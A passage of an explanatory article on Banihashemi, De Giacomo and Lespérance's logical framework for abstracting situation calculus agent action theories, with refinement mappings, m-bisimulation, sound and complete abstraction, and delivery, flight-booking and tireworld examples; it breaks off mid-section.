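# Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance on abstraction of agent action theories

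## Two descriptions of one agent and the mapping between them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on the world in pursuit of goals, and abstraction means replacing a detailed model with a simpler one that omits less important details. A detailed model of an agent lists every small action the agent can take and every condition that affects those actions. Such a model is hard to use because a planning program has to search an enormous number of action sequences, and a manager who asks what a delivery agent is doing gets an answer about individual roads, unloading and signatures. A second model of the same agent, with actions like "take route A" and "deliver the shipment", reduces both problems, but it is useful only if its conclusions also hold in the detailed model.

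Bita Banihashemi of the research institute IGDORE in Gothenburg, Giuseppe De Giacomo of Oxford and Sapienza University of Rome, and Yves Lespérance of York University in Toronto have worked out a logical account of when they do. *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2017) introduced the account in February 2017 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) revised and extended it. That version appeared in volume 348 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, according to Lespérance's page *Yves Lesperance's Recent Publications*.

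The framework builds on the situation calculus and ConGolog. The situation calculus is a logic of action that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and Raymond Reiter later put into the form usually used today. ConGolog is a language for agent programs that De Giacomo, Lespérance and Hector Levesque published in 2000.

### Situations, fluents and axioms

The situation calculus describes a world that changes only through actions. A situation is the sequence of actions performed so far, so two different sequences are different situations even if they leave the world in the same condition. The constant S0 stands for the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) stands for the sequence s followed by the action a.

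A fluent is a property or relation whose truth can change from one situation to the next, so it takes a situation as its last argument. For example, Unloaded(123, s) means that shipment 123 is off the vehicle at the end of history s. The situation argument is often left out, giving a situation-suppressed formula such as Unloaded(123), which can then be evaluated in any given situation.

A basic action theory is a set of axioms about such a world. Some of them give initial facts, such as At(123, W, S0), which places shipment 123 at the warehouse W at the start. Precondition axioms, one for each type of action, give the conditions under which the action is possible:

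`Poss(getSignature(sID), s) ≡ Unloaded(sID, s)`

The agent can get a signature for a shipment exactly when that shipment is unloaded. Successor state axioms, one for each fluent, fix how the fluent changes:

`Unloaded(sID, do(a, s)) ≡ a = unload(sID) ∨ Unloaded(sID, s)`

After action a, the shipment is unloaded if a was the act of unloading it, or if it was unloaded already. Because this axiom covers every way for the fluent to be true afterwards, it also implies that driving down a road does not change whether the shipment is unloaded. We therefore don't need a separate axiom for each action that does not change the fluent. The need for those extra axioms is the frame problem, an old difficulty in logics of action, and Reiter uses successor state axioms to avoid it.

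Successor state axioms also allow regression, a procedure that turns any question about the result of a given action sequence into a question about the initial situation, S0. For example, to find out whether Unloaded(123) holds after getSignature(123), one replaces the fluent with the right-hand side of its axiom, which reduces the question to whether Unloaded(123) held before that action. Repeating this step for each earlier action leads back to S0.

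A well-formed term can describe an impossible history. An example is do(getSignature(123), S0), because the shipment is still on the vehicle at S0. The abbreviation Executable(s) means that each action in the history s was possible when it occurred.

### What a theory entails and what it leaves open

A model of a theory is a fully specified world, with all its histories, in which every axiom is true. If the initial facts are incomplete, the theory has many models that differ on the missing facts. A theory *entails* a formula if the formula is true in every model, and a formula is *satisfiable* together with the theory if it is true in at least one model.

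Suppose a theory's axioms don't settle whether shipment 123 is a priority shipment. The shipment then has priority in some models of the theory and not in others, so the theory entails neither Priority(123, S0) nor its negation, and both are satisfiable. Banihashemi and colleagues often say that a theory "knows" what it entails and "thinks" that something can happen when that is satisfiable. These are shorthand for "in all models" and "in some model", and they apply to any theory, whether or not a real agent reasons with it.

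A sequence of actions is a plan for a goal if the theory entails that it is executable and achieves the goal. A sequence that works in only some models is not a plan, because the actual world could be one where it fails.

### Programs over a theory

A single coarse action usually corresponds to several detailed ones, with some freedom in how to carry them out. ConGolog can express that freedom. The fragment that the framework uses has these constructs, where δ stands for any program:

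- `α`, a single action, such as unload(123)
- `φ?`, a test that condition φ holds now
- `δ1; δ2`, one program and then the other
- `δ1 | δ2`, either program, with no rule for choosing
- `πx.δ`, the program δ for some choice of the object x
- `δ*`, the program δ repeated zero or more times
- `δ1 ‖ δ2`, both programs, with their actions interleaved

Two predicates define how programs run. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds if one step of δ in situation s can lead to situation s′ with δ′ still to be run, and Final(δ, s) holds if δ may stop in s. For the program unload(123); getSignature(123), one step adds unload(123) to the history and leaves getSignature(123) to run. A test φ? adds nothing to the history and lets the program continue, or stop, if φ is true. The conditional "if φ then δ1 else δ2" is shorthand for the program (φ?; δ1) | (¬φ?; δ2).

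Putting steps together gives the relation that the rest of the framework relies on:

`Do(δ, s, s′) ≐ ∃δ′. Trans*(δ, s, δ′, s′) ∧ Final(δ′, s′)`

Here Trans* means zero or more steps. Do(δ, s, s′) holds when some complete run of program δ starts in s and ends in s′. A program with choices can have several such end situations, and a program that gets stuck has none.

The framework requires programs to be *situation-determined*, which means that at any point in a run, the history so far must fix what remains of the program. For example, if all three actions are always possible, (a; b) | (a; c) and a; (b | c) allow exactly the same complete runs, a followed by b and a followed by c. After the first step, the history is do(a, s) in either case. The remainder of the first program could then be b or c, while the remainder of the second is always b | c, so only the second is situation-determined.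 The restriction excludes no behavior in this example, because the second program can replace the first. It also means that an observer who knows the program and the actions so far can tell exactly what may come next.

### The refinement mapping

The framework uses two basic action theories of the same agent, a high-level theory Dh and a low-level theory Dl. Each has finitely many action types and fluents. The theories share no vocabulary except a countably infinite set of standard names for objects. Different names stand for different objects and every object has a name, so the two theories have the same objects and differ only in their actions and fluents.

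A *refinement mapping* m from Dh to Dl is a function with two parts:

1. To every high-level action type A(x), with parameters x, it assigns a situation-determined ConGolog program over the low-level theory. The program has no free variables other than x. It specifies how the agent can carry out A(x) in detail.
2. To every high-level fluent F(x) it assigns a situation-suppressed formula in the low-level language, again with no free variables other than x. The formula gives the concrete condition under which F(x) holds.

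The function m extends to formulas and sequences of actions. The formula m(φ) is the high-level formula φ with each fluent replaced by the formula that m assigns to it. A sequence of high-level actions becomes a program that runs the actions' programs in order, and the empty sequence becomes the empty program. Any low-level run of the program m(α) is a *refinement* of the high-level action α. An action may have many refinements because programs can contain choices.

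A fluent or action can be the same at both levels. If a low-level fluent already has the right amount of detail, the designer can copy it into the high-level theory and map the copy to the original. In the delivery example below, the shipment's position and destination are handled this way.

### Shipment 123

Banihashemi and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small logistics problem, which the journal version keeps almost unchanged. Shipment 123 starts at a warehouse, W, and has to reach a cafe, Cf. A network of eight roads, a to h, connects the two through four intermediate locations, L1 to L4.

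At the high level, the agent has two actions. The action takeRoute(sID, r, o, d) takes shipment sID from origin o to destination d by route r. The shipment must be at o, the route must connect o to d, and priority shipments cannot use route B. The action deliver(sID) delivers a shipment that is at its destination. Initially, shipment 123 is at the warehouse and its destination is the cafe. Route A connects the warehouse to L2, and routes B and C connect L2 to the cafe. The axioms do not determine whether 123 is a priority shipment.

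The low level has three actions. With takeRoad(sID, t, o, d), the agent takes the shipment along a single road t, which must be open and connect o to d. The agent may not take a road that leads to L3 in bad weather or with an express shipment, as this would probably breach the promised quality of service. The action unload(sID) requires the shipment to be at its destination, and getSignature(sID) requires it to be unloaded. The low-level initial facts repeat the position and destination of shipment 123 and add a complete map. The weather is not bad, road e is the only closed road, and shipment 123 is express.

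The refinement mapping connects the two levels. Its program for takeRoute has one branch for each route, and the table shows the branch for route A, which goes through L1.

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| takeRoute(sID, r, o, d), for route A | test that r is route A (written RtA) and that it connects o to d; then takeRoad from o to L1 by some road; then takeRoad from L1 to d by some road |
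| deliver(sID) | unload(sID); getSignature(sID) |
| Delivered(sID) | Unloaded(sID) ∧ Signed(sID) |
| Priority(sID) | BadWeather ∨ Express(sID) |

In ConGolog, each "some road" in the first row is a choice of the form πt, followed by a takeRoad action along road t. The branches for routes B and C are the same except that they go through L3 and L4. Once the route r is fixed, only one branch's opening test can succeed. Within a branch, the same second leg remains whichever road the agent chooses for the first. The whole program is therefore situation-determined.

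The program for takeRoute(123, RtA, W, L2) checks that route A connects the warehouse W to L2, then picks a road from W to L1 and a road from L1 to L2. One refinement of the action is the sequence takeRoad(123, a, W, L1), takeRoad(123, b, L1, L2). After the first takeRoad the shipment is at L1, but no high-level history corresponds to that moment because takeRoute is a single step at the high level. Similarly, in the program for deliver(123), the formula Unloaded(123) ∧ Signed(123) is still false just after unload(123) and becomes true only with the signature at the end.

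The abstract fluent Priority combines a fact about the weather with a fact about the shipment. Either one rules out the roads to L3, so the difference between them doesn't matter when choosing a route. The high-level theory can therefore use a single rule that priority shipments may not take route B.

The example also shows that the two theories can differ in what they entail. The low-level theory entails Express(123), and so it entails BadWeather ∨ Express(123), the translation of Priority(123). The high-level theory entails neither Priority(123) nor its negation. No action in the example affects the weather or a shipment's class, so the low-level information does not change. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance note that one could easily add exogenous actions, which the agent does not choose, for road closures, changes in the weather and new orders.

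### Macro-actions and task networks

The action half of the mapping resembles older ideas in planning research. A macro operator is a single action that stands for a fixed sequence of steps. In hierarchical task networks (HTNs), a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only primitive actions remain. Both reduce search, and "deliver" would make a natural macro or task. Some earlier work also used the same formal tools. In 2002, Alfredo Gabaldon encoded task networks in ConGolog, and Sheila McIlraith and Ronald Fadel planned with complex actions written as programs in Golog, ConGolog's predecessor.

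Banihashemi and colleagues point to two differences from earlier work. Gabaldon works within one basic action theory, and McIlraith and Fadel compile their complex actions into a new theory that also contains the original actions, whereas the newer framework has two separate theories with a mapping between them. The second difference matters more to a human reader: the earlier approaches abstract actions or tasks but leave the fluents as they are. A planner with a "deliver" macro still describes the world in terms of unloading, signatures and closed roads. The high-level delivery theory contains none of those terms, and its user can state a goal such as Delivered(123) without knowing what delivery consists of. Banihashemi and colleagues compare their approach to Global-As-View, a data integration technique in which each relation in a shared vocabulary is a query over the underlying databases.

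A designer who writes a separate high-level theory by hand can get its axioms wrong. Compiled macros largely avoid this risk because their preconditions and effects come from the low-level actions they combine. The definition of a refinement mapping does not prevent such mistakes. A mapping that sent Delivered(sID) to Express(sID) would satisfy both clauses of the definition, but shipment 123 would then count as delivered before it left the warehouse.

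## When the high-level description is a sound or complete abstraction

The framework allows useless mappings, such as one that sends Delivered to Express, so it needs a test of whether the high-level theory, read through the mapping, agrees with the low-level one. Banihashemi and colleagues first define agreement between one high-level model and one low-level model, then extend the definition to the theories, each of which usually has many models.

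### Matching two models step by step

Take a model Mh of the high-level theory and a model Ml of the low-level theory. A situation sh in Mh and a situation sl in Ml are *m-isomorphic* if they agree on every high-level fluent F, for every choice of objects x:

`F(x) holds at sh in Mh  if and only if  m(F(x)) holds at sl in Ml`

They then also agree on every formula built from those fluents. Shipment 123 is express in every low-level model of the delivery example, so a low-level initial situation can be m-isomorphic only to a high-level one in which shipment 123 has priority.

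The two models must also go on agreeing as the agent acts. For this, the framework adapts bisimulation, a notion from Robin Milner's work on comparing programs. An *m-bisimulation* is a set B of pairs (sh, sl) in which every pair meets three conditions:

1. The situations sh and sl are m-isomorphic.
2. If a high-level action A(x) is possible at sh, then some complete run of its program m(A(x)) starts at sl, and the situations that result at the two levels are again a pair in B:
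   `Poss(A(x), sh) ⊃ ∃sl′. Do(m(A(x)), sl, sl′) ∧ (do(A(x), sh), sl′) ∈ B`
3. If any complete run of m(A(x)) leads from sl to a situation sl′, then A(x) is possible at sh, and the resulting situations are again a pair in B:
   `Do(m(A(x)), sl, sl′) ⊃ Poss(A(x), sh) ∧ (do(A(x), sh), sl′) ∈ B`

The models Mh and Ml are *m-bisimilar*, written Mh ∼m Ml, if some m-bisimulation contains the pair of their initial situations. Only one low-level run has to carry out a high-level action, but every low-level run of the action's program has to match it. Situations partway through a run don't have to be paired with a high-level situation.

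If a high-level model Mh and a low-level model Ml are m-bisimilar, the same sequences of high-level actions are executable in both, and the same high-level formulas hold afterwards. More precisely, for any sequence α of high-level actions and any high-level formula φ, α is executable in Mh and φ is true afterwards if and only if Ml contains a run of m(α) that ends with m(φ) true.

### Sound and complete abstraction

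The theory Dh is a *sound abstraction* of the theory Dl relative to m if for every model Ml of Dl there is a model Mh of Dh with Mh ∼m Ml. It is a *complete abstraction* if for every model Mh of Dh there is a model Ml of Dl with Mh ∼m Ml.

The direction matters because an agent with incomplete information doesn't know which low-level model describes the actual world. If the abstraction is sound, the high-level theory has a model that matches it, whichever one it is. The theory may also have models that match no low-level model, which make it less informative but never wrong. If the abstraction is complete, every high-level model matches a low-level one, but some low-level models may have no match. If one of those describes the actual world, the high-level theory can entail something false.

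| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| What one theory entails, the other entails too | from high level to low level | from low level to high level |
| What is satisfiable with one theory is satisfiable with the other | from low level to high level | from high level to low level |

Banihashemi and colleagues give a small example of a complete abstraction that is not sound. The example uses bare letters, but it can be read as a story about a gate. Pressing a switch opens the gate if the power is connected, and the agent can drive through only if the gate is open. The low-level theory does not specify whether the power is connected. In the high-level theory, the power is disconnected, the gate stays closed and driving through is impossible. The abstraction is complete because the high-level theory's one model matches the low-level models without power. It is not sound because, if the power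 is connected, the agent can open the gate and drive through, which the high-level theory rules out.

### What soundness gives a planner

The main result for planning is Theorem 5. Suppose that Dh is a sound abstraction of Dl, and that Dh entails that the plan α can be carried out and makes φ true. Then Dl, together with the axioms that define how ConGolog programs run, entails

`∃s. Do(m(α), S0, s) ∧ m(φ)[s]`

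where m(φ)[s] means that m(φ) holds in situation s. In words, some refinement of the plan works at the low level. The proof is short. Take any low-level model. By soundness it has an m-bisimilar high-level model, the plan works in that model because it works in all of them, and m-bisimilarity carries the success back down.

The argument treats each model separately, so the refinement may differ between models. Suppose two roads led from the warehouse to L1 and the low-level theory entailed that exactly one was open, but not which. Every model would then contain a way to take route A, but no fixed list of roads would work in all of them. The theorem guarantees a single concrete plan if the low-level theory has complete information, meaning it has only one model. Since every object has a standard name, one can then write out the successful run as an explicit sequence of actions.

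Soundness also restricts what the refinements of an action can do. By Corollary 6, any two complete runs of m(α) from the initial situation, within the same low-level model, end in situations that agree on every high-level formula:

`if Do(m(α), S0, s1) and Do(m(α), S0, s2), then m(φ)[s1] ≡ m(φ)[s2]`

This is because both end situations correspond to the same high-level situation, do(α, S0), where φ cannot be both true and false. A designer therefore cannot merge routes B and C into one action and keep a high-level fluent that records whether the shipment passed through L3. For the same reason, a coin flip cannot be a single high-level action in this version of the framework if the high-level fluents distinguish heads from tails.

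By Corollary 9, if some refinement of the sequence α1, …, αn achieves φ, then every complete refinement achieves φ, α1 has a refinement at the start, and each later αi has a refinement after *any* refinement of the actions before it. The agent can therefore refine the actions one at a time and never has to go back and change earlier refinements.

To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, suppose a plan has six high-level actions, each takes two low-level actions to carry out, and the agent has ten low-level actions to choose from at each step. There are 10¹² possible sequences of twelve low-level actions. A planner that already has the high-level plan must try at most 10² = 100 two-action sequences for each high-level action, or 600 in total. But if an early choice could block a later action, the planner might have to backtrack through all 100⁶ = 10¹² combinations.

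The figure of 600 doesn't include the work of finding the high-level plan and writing the high-level theory. This extra work is one reason abstraction doesn't always save time, as Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992) pointed out in *A theory of abstraction*. In their experiments with automated reasoning, abstraction saved time in many cases but not all.

### Route C and route B

In the delivery example, the high-level theory entails that shipment 123 can go by route A to L2, then by route C to the cafe, and that delivering it there achieves Delivered(123). Route C is open to priority shipments, so the plan works whether or not 123 is one. It refines to six low-level actions:

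| High-level action | Low-level actions |
|---|---|
| takeRoute(123, RtA, W, L2) | takeRoad(123, a, W, L1); takeRoad(123, b, L1, L2) |
| takeRoute(123, RtC, L2, Cf) | takeRoad(123, f, L2, L4); takeRoad(123, g, L4, Cf) |
| deliver(123) | unload(123); getSignature(123) |

The last action makes the translated goal true. The low-level theory has more than one model because, for example, it does not specify the class of other shipments. But nothing it leaves open affects these six actions, so the same sequence works in every model.

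With route B in place of route C, the sequence is executable in some models of the high-level theory and not in others, because the theory leaves the shipment's priority open. The low-level theory bars express shipment 123 from L3 and so entails that the sequence has no refinement. A high-level model in which 123 lacks priority has no m-bisimilar low-level model, so the abstraction, though sound, is not complete.

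This gap does not lead the agent to adopt a bad plan, because a plan has to work in all models and the route B sequence doesn't. But incompleteness can keep the agent from finding a good plan. If route C did not exist, the weather were good and 123 were not express, the low-level theory would entail that route B works, while a high-level theory with no information about priority would not entail that any plan works. With a complete abstraction, whenever the low-level theory entails that a high-level sequence can be carried out successfully, the high-level theory also entails that the sequence succeeds.

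Banihashemi and colleagues make the delivery abstraction complete by adding to the high-level theory the fact Priority(123, S0) and a full specification of which routes connect which places. The specification is necessary because the original theory lists three connections without excluding others, so some of its models contain routes that the complete low-level map excludes.

### Checking an abstraction

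By Theorem 10, Dh is a sound abstraction exactly when the low-level theory entails three conditions. Soundness can therefore be checked through these conditions instead of by going through all the models, of which there may be infinitely many.

Condition (a) requires the low-level initial facts to entail m(φ) for every high-level initial fact φ. The other two conditions must hold at S0 and after every sequence of complete refinements of high-level actions. The framework describes such sequences with a program, ANYSEQHL, which repeatedly picks any high-level action and runs its refinement.

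Condition (b) concerns preconditions. At each of these situations s, the translated precondition of a high-level action must be true exactly when its program has a complete run:

`m(φ_A(x))[s] ≡ ∃s′. Do(m(A(x)), s, s′)`

where φ_A is the right-hand side of A's precondition axiom. For deliver(123), the high-level precondition is that the shipment is at its destination. This is also the precondition of unload(123), and unloading makes getSignature(123) possible, so the condition holds. It would fail for takeRoute if the low-level facts closed every road from W to L1, because the high-level theory would still allow route A.

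Condition (c) concerns effects. Whenever a complete run of m(A(x)) leads from s to s′, the high-level successor state axiom for every fluent F must, once translated, predict the result correctly:

`m(φ_F,A(y, x))[s] ≡ m(F(y))[s′]`

Here φ_F,A is the right-hand side of F's successor state axiom when the action is A. The condition rules out mapping Delivered to Express, because the high-level axiom makes Delivered true after deliver, but delivering an ordinary shipment does not make it express.

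According to the journal version, the delivery example passes all three tests, but the proof requires that a shipment be in only one place at a time, and the published axioms don't include this assumption. The initial facts put shipment 123 at W but don't rule out that it is also at L1. If it were in both places, driving through L1 would remove it from L1 at the low level, but the high-level axiom for route A would leave it there, so condition (c) would fail. Adding the assumption to both theories fixes the example. The omission is minor, but it shows how easily a hand-written abstraction can depend on an unstated assumption.

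All three conditions apply only to what happens through refinements of high-level actions. If a low-level road closure were an exogenous action with no high-level counterpart, ANYSEQHL would not include it, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the situations that followed. To cover such events, the designer has to represent them at the high level too.

By Theorem 14, a sound abstraction is also complete if and only if every model of the high-level initial facts has an initial situation m-isomorphic to that of some model of the low-level initial facts. There is no need to check preconditions and effects again, because soundness already ensures that they match in every low-level model. The original delivery theory fails this condition because it has initial models in which 123 lacks priority. If the high-level initial facts determine the answer to every high-level question, and the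 low-level theory has at least one model, soundness alone implies completeness.

### Earlier logical theories of abstraction

Logicians had already compared detailed and simplified theories that did not involve actions. They knew that simplifying a theory could create false conclusions, which David Plaisted called the "false proof" problem in 1981. Suppose a theory contains the rules that Japanese cars are reliable and European cars are fast. If we rename both kinds "foreign car", the simplified theory implies that a European car is reliable.

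Giunchiglia and Walsh classified abstractions by their effect on what one can prove. They treated an abstraction as a function that translates each formula of a detailed, or "ground", system into a formula of an abstract one. In a *theorem-decreasing* abstraction, a formula is a theorem of the ground system whenever its translation is a theorem of the abstract system. In a *theorem-increasing* abstraction, the translation of every ground theorem is an abstract theorem. A *theorem-constant* abstraction has both properties. Banihashemi and colleagues relate these classes, respectively, to sound abstractions, complete abstractions, and abstractions that are both, although their mapping translates in the opposite direction, from abstract to detailed.

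Giunchiglia and Walsh were especially interested in theorem-increasing abstractions, even though these allow false proofs. A program can find a proof in the simpler system and use it as an outline for a real one, discarding the outline if the details can't be filled in. The 1974 planner ABSTRIPS did something similar by ignoring some preconditions at first. A complete but unsound abstraction can help in the same way if the planner checks each result at the low level. People who will rely on the high-level answer without such a check need a sound abstraction.

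In *A Semantic Theory of Abstractions* (1995), Pandurang Nayak and Alon Levy objected that a purely syntactic account does not capture the assumptions that justify an abstraction. Their approach first abstracts the intended model of the domain, then writes formulas that describe the result. Their "model increasing" abstractions produce no false proofs and closely resemble sound abstractions. Nayak and Levy also let the abstract theory omit objects, whereas Banihashemi and colleagues keep the same objects at both levels for simplicity.

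For a static theory, the models only need to agree on the facts, which is roughly what m-isomorphism requires. An agent's actions change those facts and determine what it can do next, so m-bisimulation also requires two other conditions.

### Does bisimulation ask too much?

Some researchers who adopted the framework found m-bisimulation too strict. In 2021, Cui, Liu and Luo extended it in *A Uniform Abstraction Framework for Generalized Planning* to problems where one plan must work for many similar cases. For example, one plan can clear block A in a tower of any height by removing the top block until none is left above A. Their high-level theory can count the blocks above A, and the two levels need not contain the same objects.

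They split m-bisimulation into two relations. An *m-simulation* requires that whenever a refinement of a high-level action can occur, the high-level action can occur too. An *m-back-simulation* requires the converse. Both keep the agreement on high-level fluents and add conditions on program termination and infinite histories. In their version of a sound abstraction, every low-level model must have a high-level model related to it by m-simulation and one related to it by m-back-simulation, but no single relation has to work in both directions.

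This is enough to transfer what Cui and colleagues call strong solutions. If a high-level program is guaranteed to reach the goal unless its execution aborts, its low-level translation is too. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) later automated the check for a class of such problems. According to Banihashemi and colleagues, the system from that paper verified hand-made abstractions in several domains in reasonable time.

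An invented example shows why the words "unless its execution aborts" matter. Suppose a driver can park in front of the cafe or behind it, but can unload only in front. The high-level theory records only that the shipment is at the cafe and allows delivery from there. Every successful low-level delivery matches a high-level one, and the high-level plan "drive, then deliver" has a successful refinement, so simulations exist in both directions. But m-bisimulation fails, because the high-level theory allows delivery even after the driver has parked behind the cafe. A planner that refined "drive" first could get stuck behind the cafe, which is what Corollary 9 rules out.

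In a footnote to the journal version, Banihashemi and colleagues accept that the weaker relations give interesting results about the existence of plans, but they consider m-bisimulation simpler and more intuitive. They argue that with perfect information and a single model, one would expect the models at the two levels to be m-bisimilar. If the information is incomplete but consistent across the levels, they say their definition of soundness seems sufficient for the results they want, though the question deserves more analysis. The parking example suggests a stronger argument for m-bisimulation than simplicity. An agent that commits to each step before working out the next needs a guarantee that no permitted refinement leads to a dead end, which the weaker relations do not provide.

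## Carrying abilities down when the agent senses or cannot control outcomes

The planning theorem applies to sequences of high-level actions that an agent can fix in advance and that work in every model. Many achievable goals have no such plan. Suppose a travel-planning agent has to book customer C1 a business seat on flight F1 if an upgrade is available, and an economy seat otherwise, but its theory doesn't settle whether an upgrade is available. Booking business may be impossible, while booking economy is always possible but meets the goal only if there is no upgrade. No single sequence works in every model, but the agent can easily achieve the goal by first checking whether an upgrade is available.

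An agent may also be unable to control the outcomes of its actions. For example, a driver can choose a road but can't control whether a tire goes flat. In both cases the agent needs a *strategy*, a rule for choosing its next action based on what has happened so far. The agent is *able* to achieve a goal if some strategy reaches it whatever the agent finds out and whatever the environment does. In *Abstraction of Agents Executing Online and their Abilities in the Situation Calculus* (2018), Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance asked when such a strategy carries over from the high level to the low level for an agent that learns as it acts.

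### Sensing, and how the two levels can drift apart

The travel agent is their running example. Its refinement mapping is short:

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Upg(c), an upgrade is possible for customer c | AirMiles(c) ∨ Promotion(c) |
| Booked(c, cls, f) | Selected(c, cls, f) ∧ Paid(c, cls, f) |
| book(c, cls, f) | selFlt(c, cls, f); pay(c, cls, f) |

To sense whether an upgrade is available, the agent first performs an ordinary action, qryUpg(c). An exogenous action, repUpg(c, x), then delivers the answer. The action repUpg(c, 1) is possible only if an upgrade is available, and repUpg(c, 0) only if one is not. When repUpg(C1, 1) occurs, the agent adds to its theory the fact that this action was possible, and Upg(C1) follows. In general, after a sequence of actions a, the agent reasons with its original theory plus the statement that a was executable, which the paper abbreviates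 as Sensed(a). Any exogenous action can inform the agent in this way, whether or not it answers a query.

Each level updates its own theory, so the two theories may entail different things. Some differences are harmless, because a sound abstraction may entail less than the detailed theory. For example, the low-level reports distinguish air miles from promotions, so the low-level theory may entail AirMiles(C1) while the high-level theory entails only Upg(C1).

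Trouble starts when it knows more. Banihashemi and colleagues show this with an example in bare letters, which carries over to flight booking. Suppose the designer maps the report repUpg(c, 1) to this program:

`(AirMiles(c) ∨ Promotion(c))?; message(c)`

Suppose also that message(c) can arrive after a query regardless of the customer's status. The program has a complete run exactly when the report is possible, so the abstraction can be sound at the start. After the report, the high-level theory entails that C1 can have an upgrade. At the low level, however, the agent has observed only a message that could have arrived anyway. The test restricts which histories count as runs of the program, but it gives the agent no information. The updated low-level theory still has a model in which C1 has neither air miles nor a promotion, and no model of the updated high-level theory matches it. The abstraction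 is therefore no longer sound, and a high-level strategy that now includes booking a business seat may be impossible to carry out.

Their Theorem 1 gives a condition that prevents this. Let α be the high-level actions so far, a the low-level actions that carried them out, and C the axioms for ConGolog. If the abstraction was sound at the start, and

`Dl ∪ C ∪ Sensed(a) entails Do(m(α), S0, do(a, S0))`

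then the updated high-level theory is a sound abstraction of the updated low-level theory. In words, the agent must know, from its low-level theory and what it has observed, that it has just carried out α. A designer can secure this by adding a confirming exogenous action that is possible only when the tested condition holds. Banihashemi and colleagues think the condition is not too difficult to guarantee in practice, though it does oblige the designer to look at every test whose result the agent might not know.

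### From a high-level strategy to a low-level one

The paper defines ability through a relation AbleBy(δ, a, γ), which holds when an agent that has already seen the actions a can complete the task δ by following the strategy γ. It is the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

- If the agent knows that δ is complete, it is able to complete δ by stopping.
- If the agent knows that it can perform some ordinary action as the next step of δ, and γ would complete the rest, it is able to complete δ by performing that action and then following γ.
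- If some exogenous action may occur next, and for every one that may occur the agent has a strategy to complete the rest, it is able to complete δ by waiting and then following the strategy for whichever occurs.

The agent must know that its own next action is possible, but it must also prepare for every exogenous action that its theory does not rule out. The definition covers only strategies of bounded length, so it excludes those that retry an action until it works.

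For the flight, the high-level strategy is to query, wait for the report, and book business or economy based on it. In the low-level version, the agent queries air miles and promotions separately. It selects and pays for a business seat if either answer is positive, and an economy seat if both are negative.

Soundness alone does not guarantee that a low-level version exists. The main result, Theorem 3, also needs seven assumptions:

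| Assumption | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | At every point either the agent or the environment has the turn, and the agent knows which |
| 3 | Everything that happens at the low level is part of a refinement of some high-level action |
| 4 | After any completed high-level actions, if no refinement of an ordinary action is possible, a refinement of an exogenous one is |
| 5 | After carrying out high-level actions, the agent knows that it has done so |
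| 6 | If the agent knows that an ordinary high-level action has a refinement, it has a strategy for completing one |
| 7 | If a refinement of an exogenous high-level action may occur, one will finish however the agent and environment act |

Under these assumptions, if the agent has a high-level strategy for a task, it also has a low-level strategy that carries out a refinement of it. If the high-level theory entails that φ holds once the task is complete, the low-level strategy achieves m(φ). The agent can also work out the low-level strategy one high-level step at a time, executing each step before refining the next.

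A sound high-level theory may still allow an exogenous event that the low-level theory rules out, so an agent relying on the high-level theory could wait for a report that will never come. Assumption 4 prevents this. Requiring a complete abstraction would also prevent it, but Banihashemi and colleagues consider that more restrictive.

Assumption 3 looks hardest to meet outside a carefully designed system, since it rules out road closures and other events with no high-level counterpart. According to the paper, some of the assumptions can be verified with straightforward entailment checks. It leaves methods for checking the rest to future work. It gives no general computational results, but notes that conditional planning becomes feasible if the high-level theory is propositional, because the abstract system then has finitely many states.

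### When the environment chooses the outcome

The 2018 account treats every outside influence as a separate exogenous action. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, instead build the uncertain outcome into the action. In their example, the agent chooses the *agent action* drive(o, d), to drive from o to d, and the environment adds a reaction r, either FlatTire or NoFlatTire, which gives the complete *system action* drive(o, d, r). Whether the agent can attempt the action must not depend on the reaction, and every possible agent action must have at least one possible reaction.

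Because the reaction is a parameter, driving with a flat and driving without one are different system actions. Each has a definite effect, so successor state axioms still work. A coin flip can now also be a single high-level action, because heads and tails belong to different system actions.

A refinement mapping now has three parts. The function ma sends each high-level agent action to a program of low-level agent actions, ms sends each high-level system action to a program of low-level system actions, and mf translates fluents as before. The programs from ma and ms have to fit together, so the paper requires the mapping to be *proper*. After any refinement of high-level system actions that ends in a situation s, the low-level theory must entail, for every high-level action A(x) and every situation s′:

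`Do_ag(ma(A(x)), s, s′) ≡ ∃e. Do(ms(A(x, e)), s, s′)`

Here Do_ag means that the agent's program can lead from s to s′ under some environment reactions. The left-to-right direction of the condition requires every low-level outcome of the agent's program to correspond to some high-level reaction e. The right-to-left direction requires that the agent's program can produce every outcome listed at the high level.

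### The tireworld

The example is a small version of the triangle tireworld problem, in which a car starts at location 11 and has to reach 13. Eight two-way roads connect the six locations: 11–12, 12–13, 11–21, 12–21, 12–22, 13–22, 21–31 and 22–31. Any drive may cause a flat tire, the car can't leave a location with a flat, and only 21, 22 and 31 have spares.

The high level combines driving and repair into one action, driveAndTryFix(o, d), with the agent program

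`drive(o, d); if ¬Flat then nil else (if ¬Spare(d) then nil else fixFlatTire(d))`

where nil is the empty program. The corresponding system program also records which of three high-level reactions occurred: no flat, a flat that the agent fixed, or a flat with no spare to fix it.

Driving from 11 to 12 and then to 13 is a *weak* plan, which succeeds for some environment reactions but not others. A flat on the first drive strands the car at 12. The longer route 11–21–31–22–13 gives a *strong* plan, which succeeds however the environment reacts, because the agent can repair a flat at each stop before 13. A flat on the last drive doesn't matter because the goal is only to be at 13.

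Weak plans carry down to the low level whenever the two models are m-bisimilar and the mapping is proper. Strong plans need something more, because m-bisimulation compares only completed runs of a high-level action's program. An invented variant shows why that matters. Replace driveAndTryFix with driveSafely(o, d), and map it to this program:

`drive(o, d); ¬Flat?`

Every complete run ends at d with the tires intact, so a high-level theory in which driveSafely always succeeds can match the low-level theory step by step. In that high-level theory, 11–12–13 is a strong plan, even though a flat on the way to 12 still leaves the low-level agent stuck partway through the program.

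The paper offers two constraints that rule this out. Both apply to any high-level agent action whose program has at least one complete run in the current situation:

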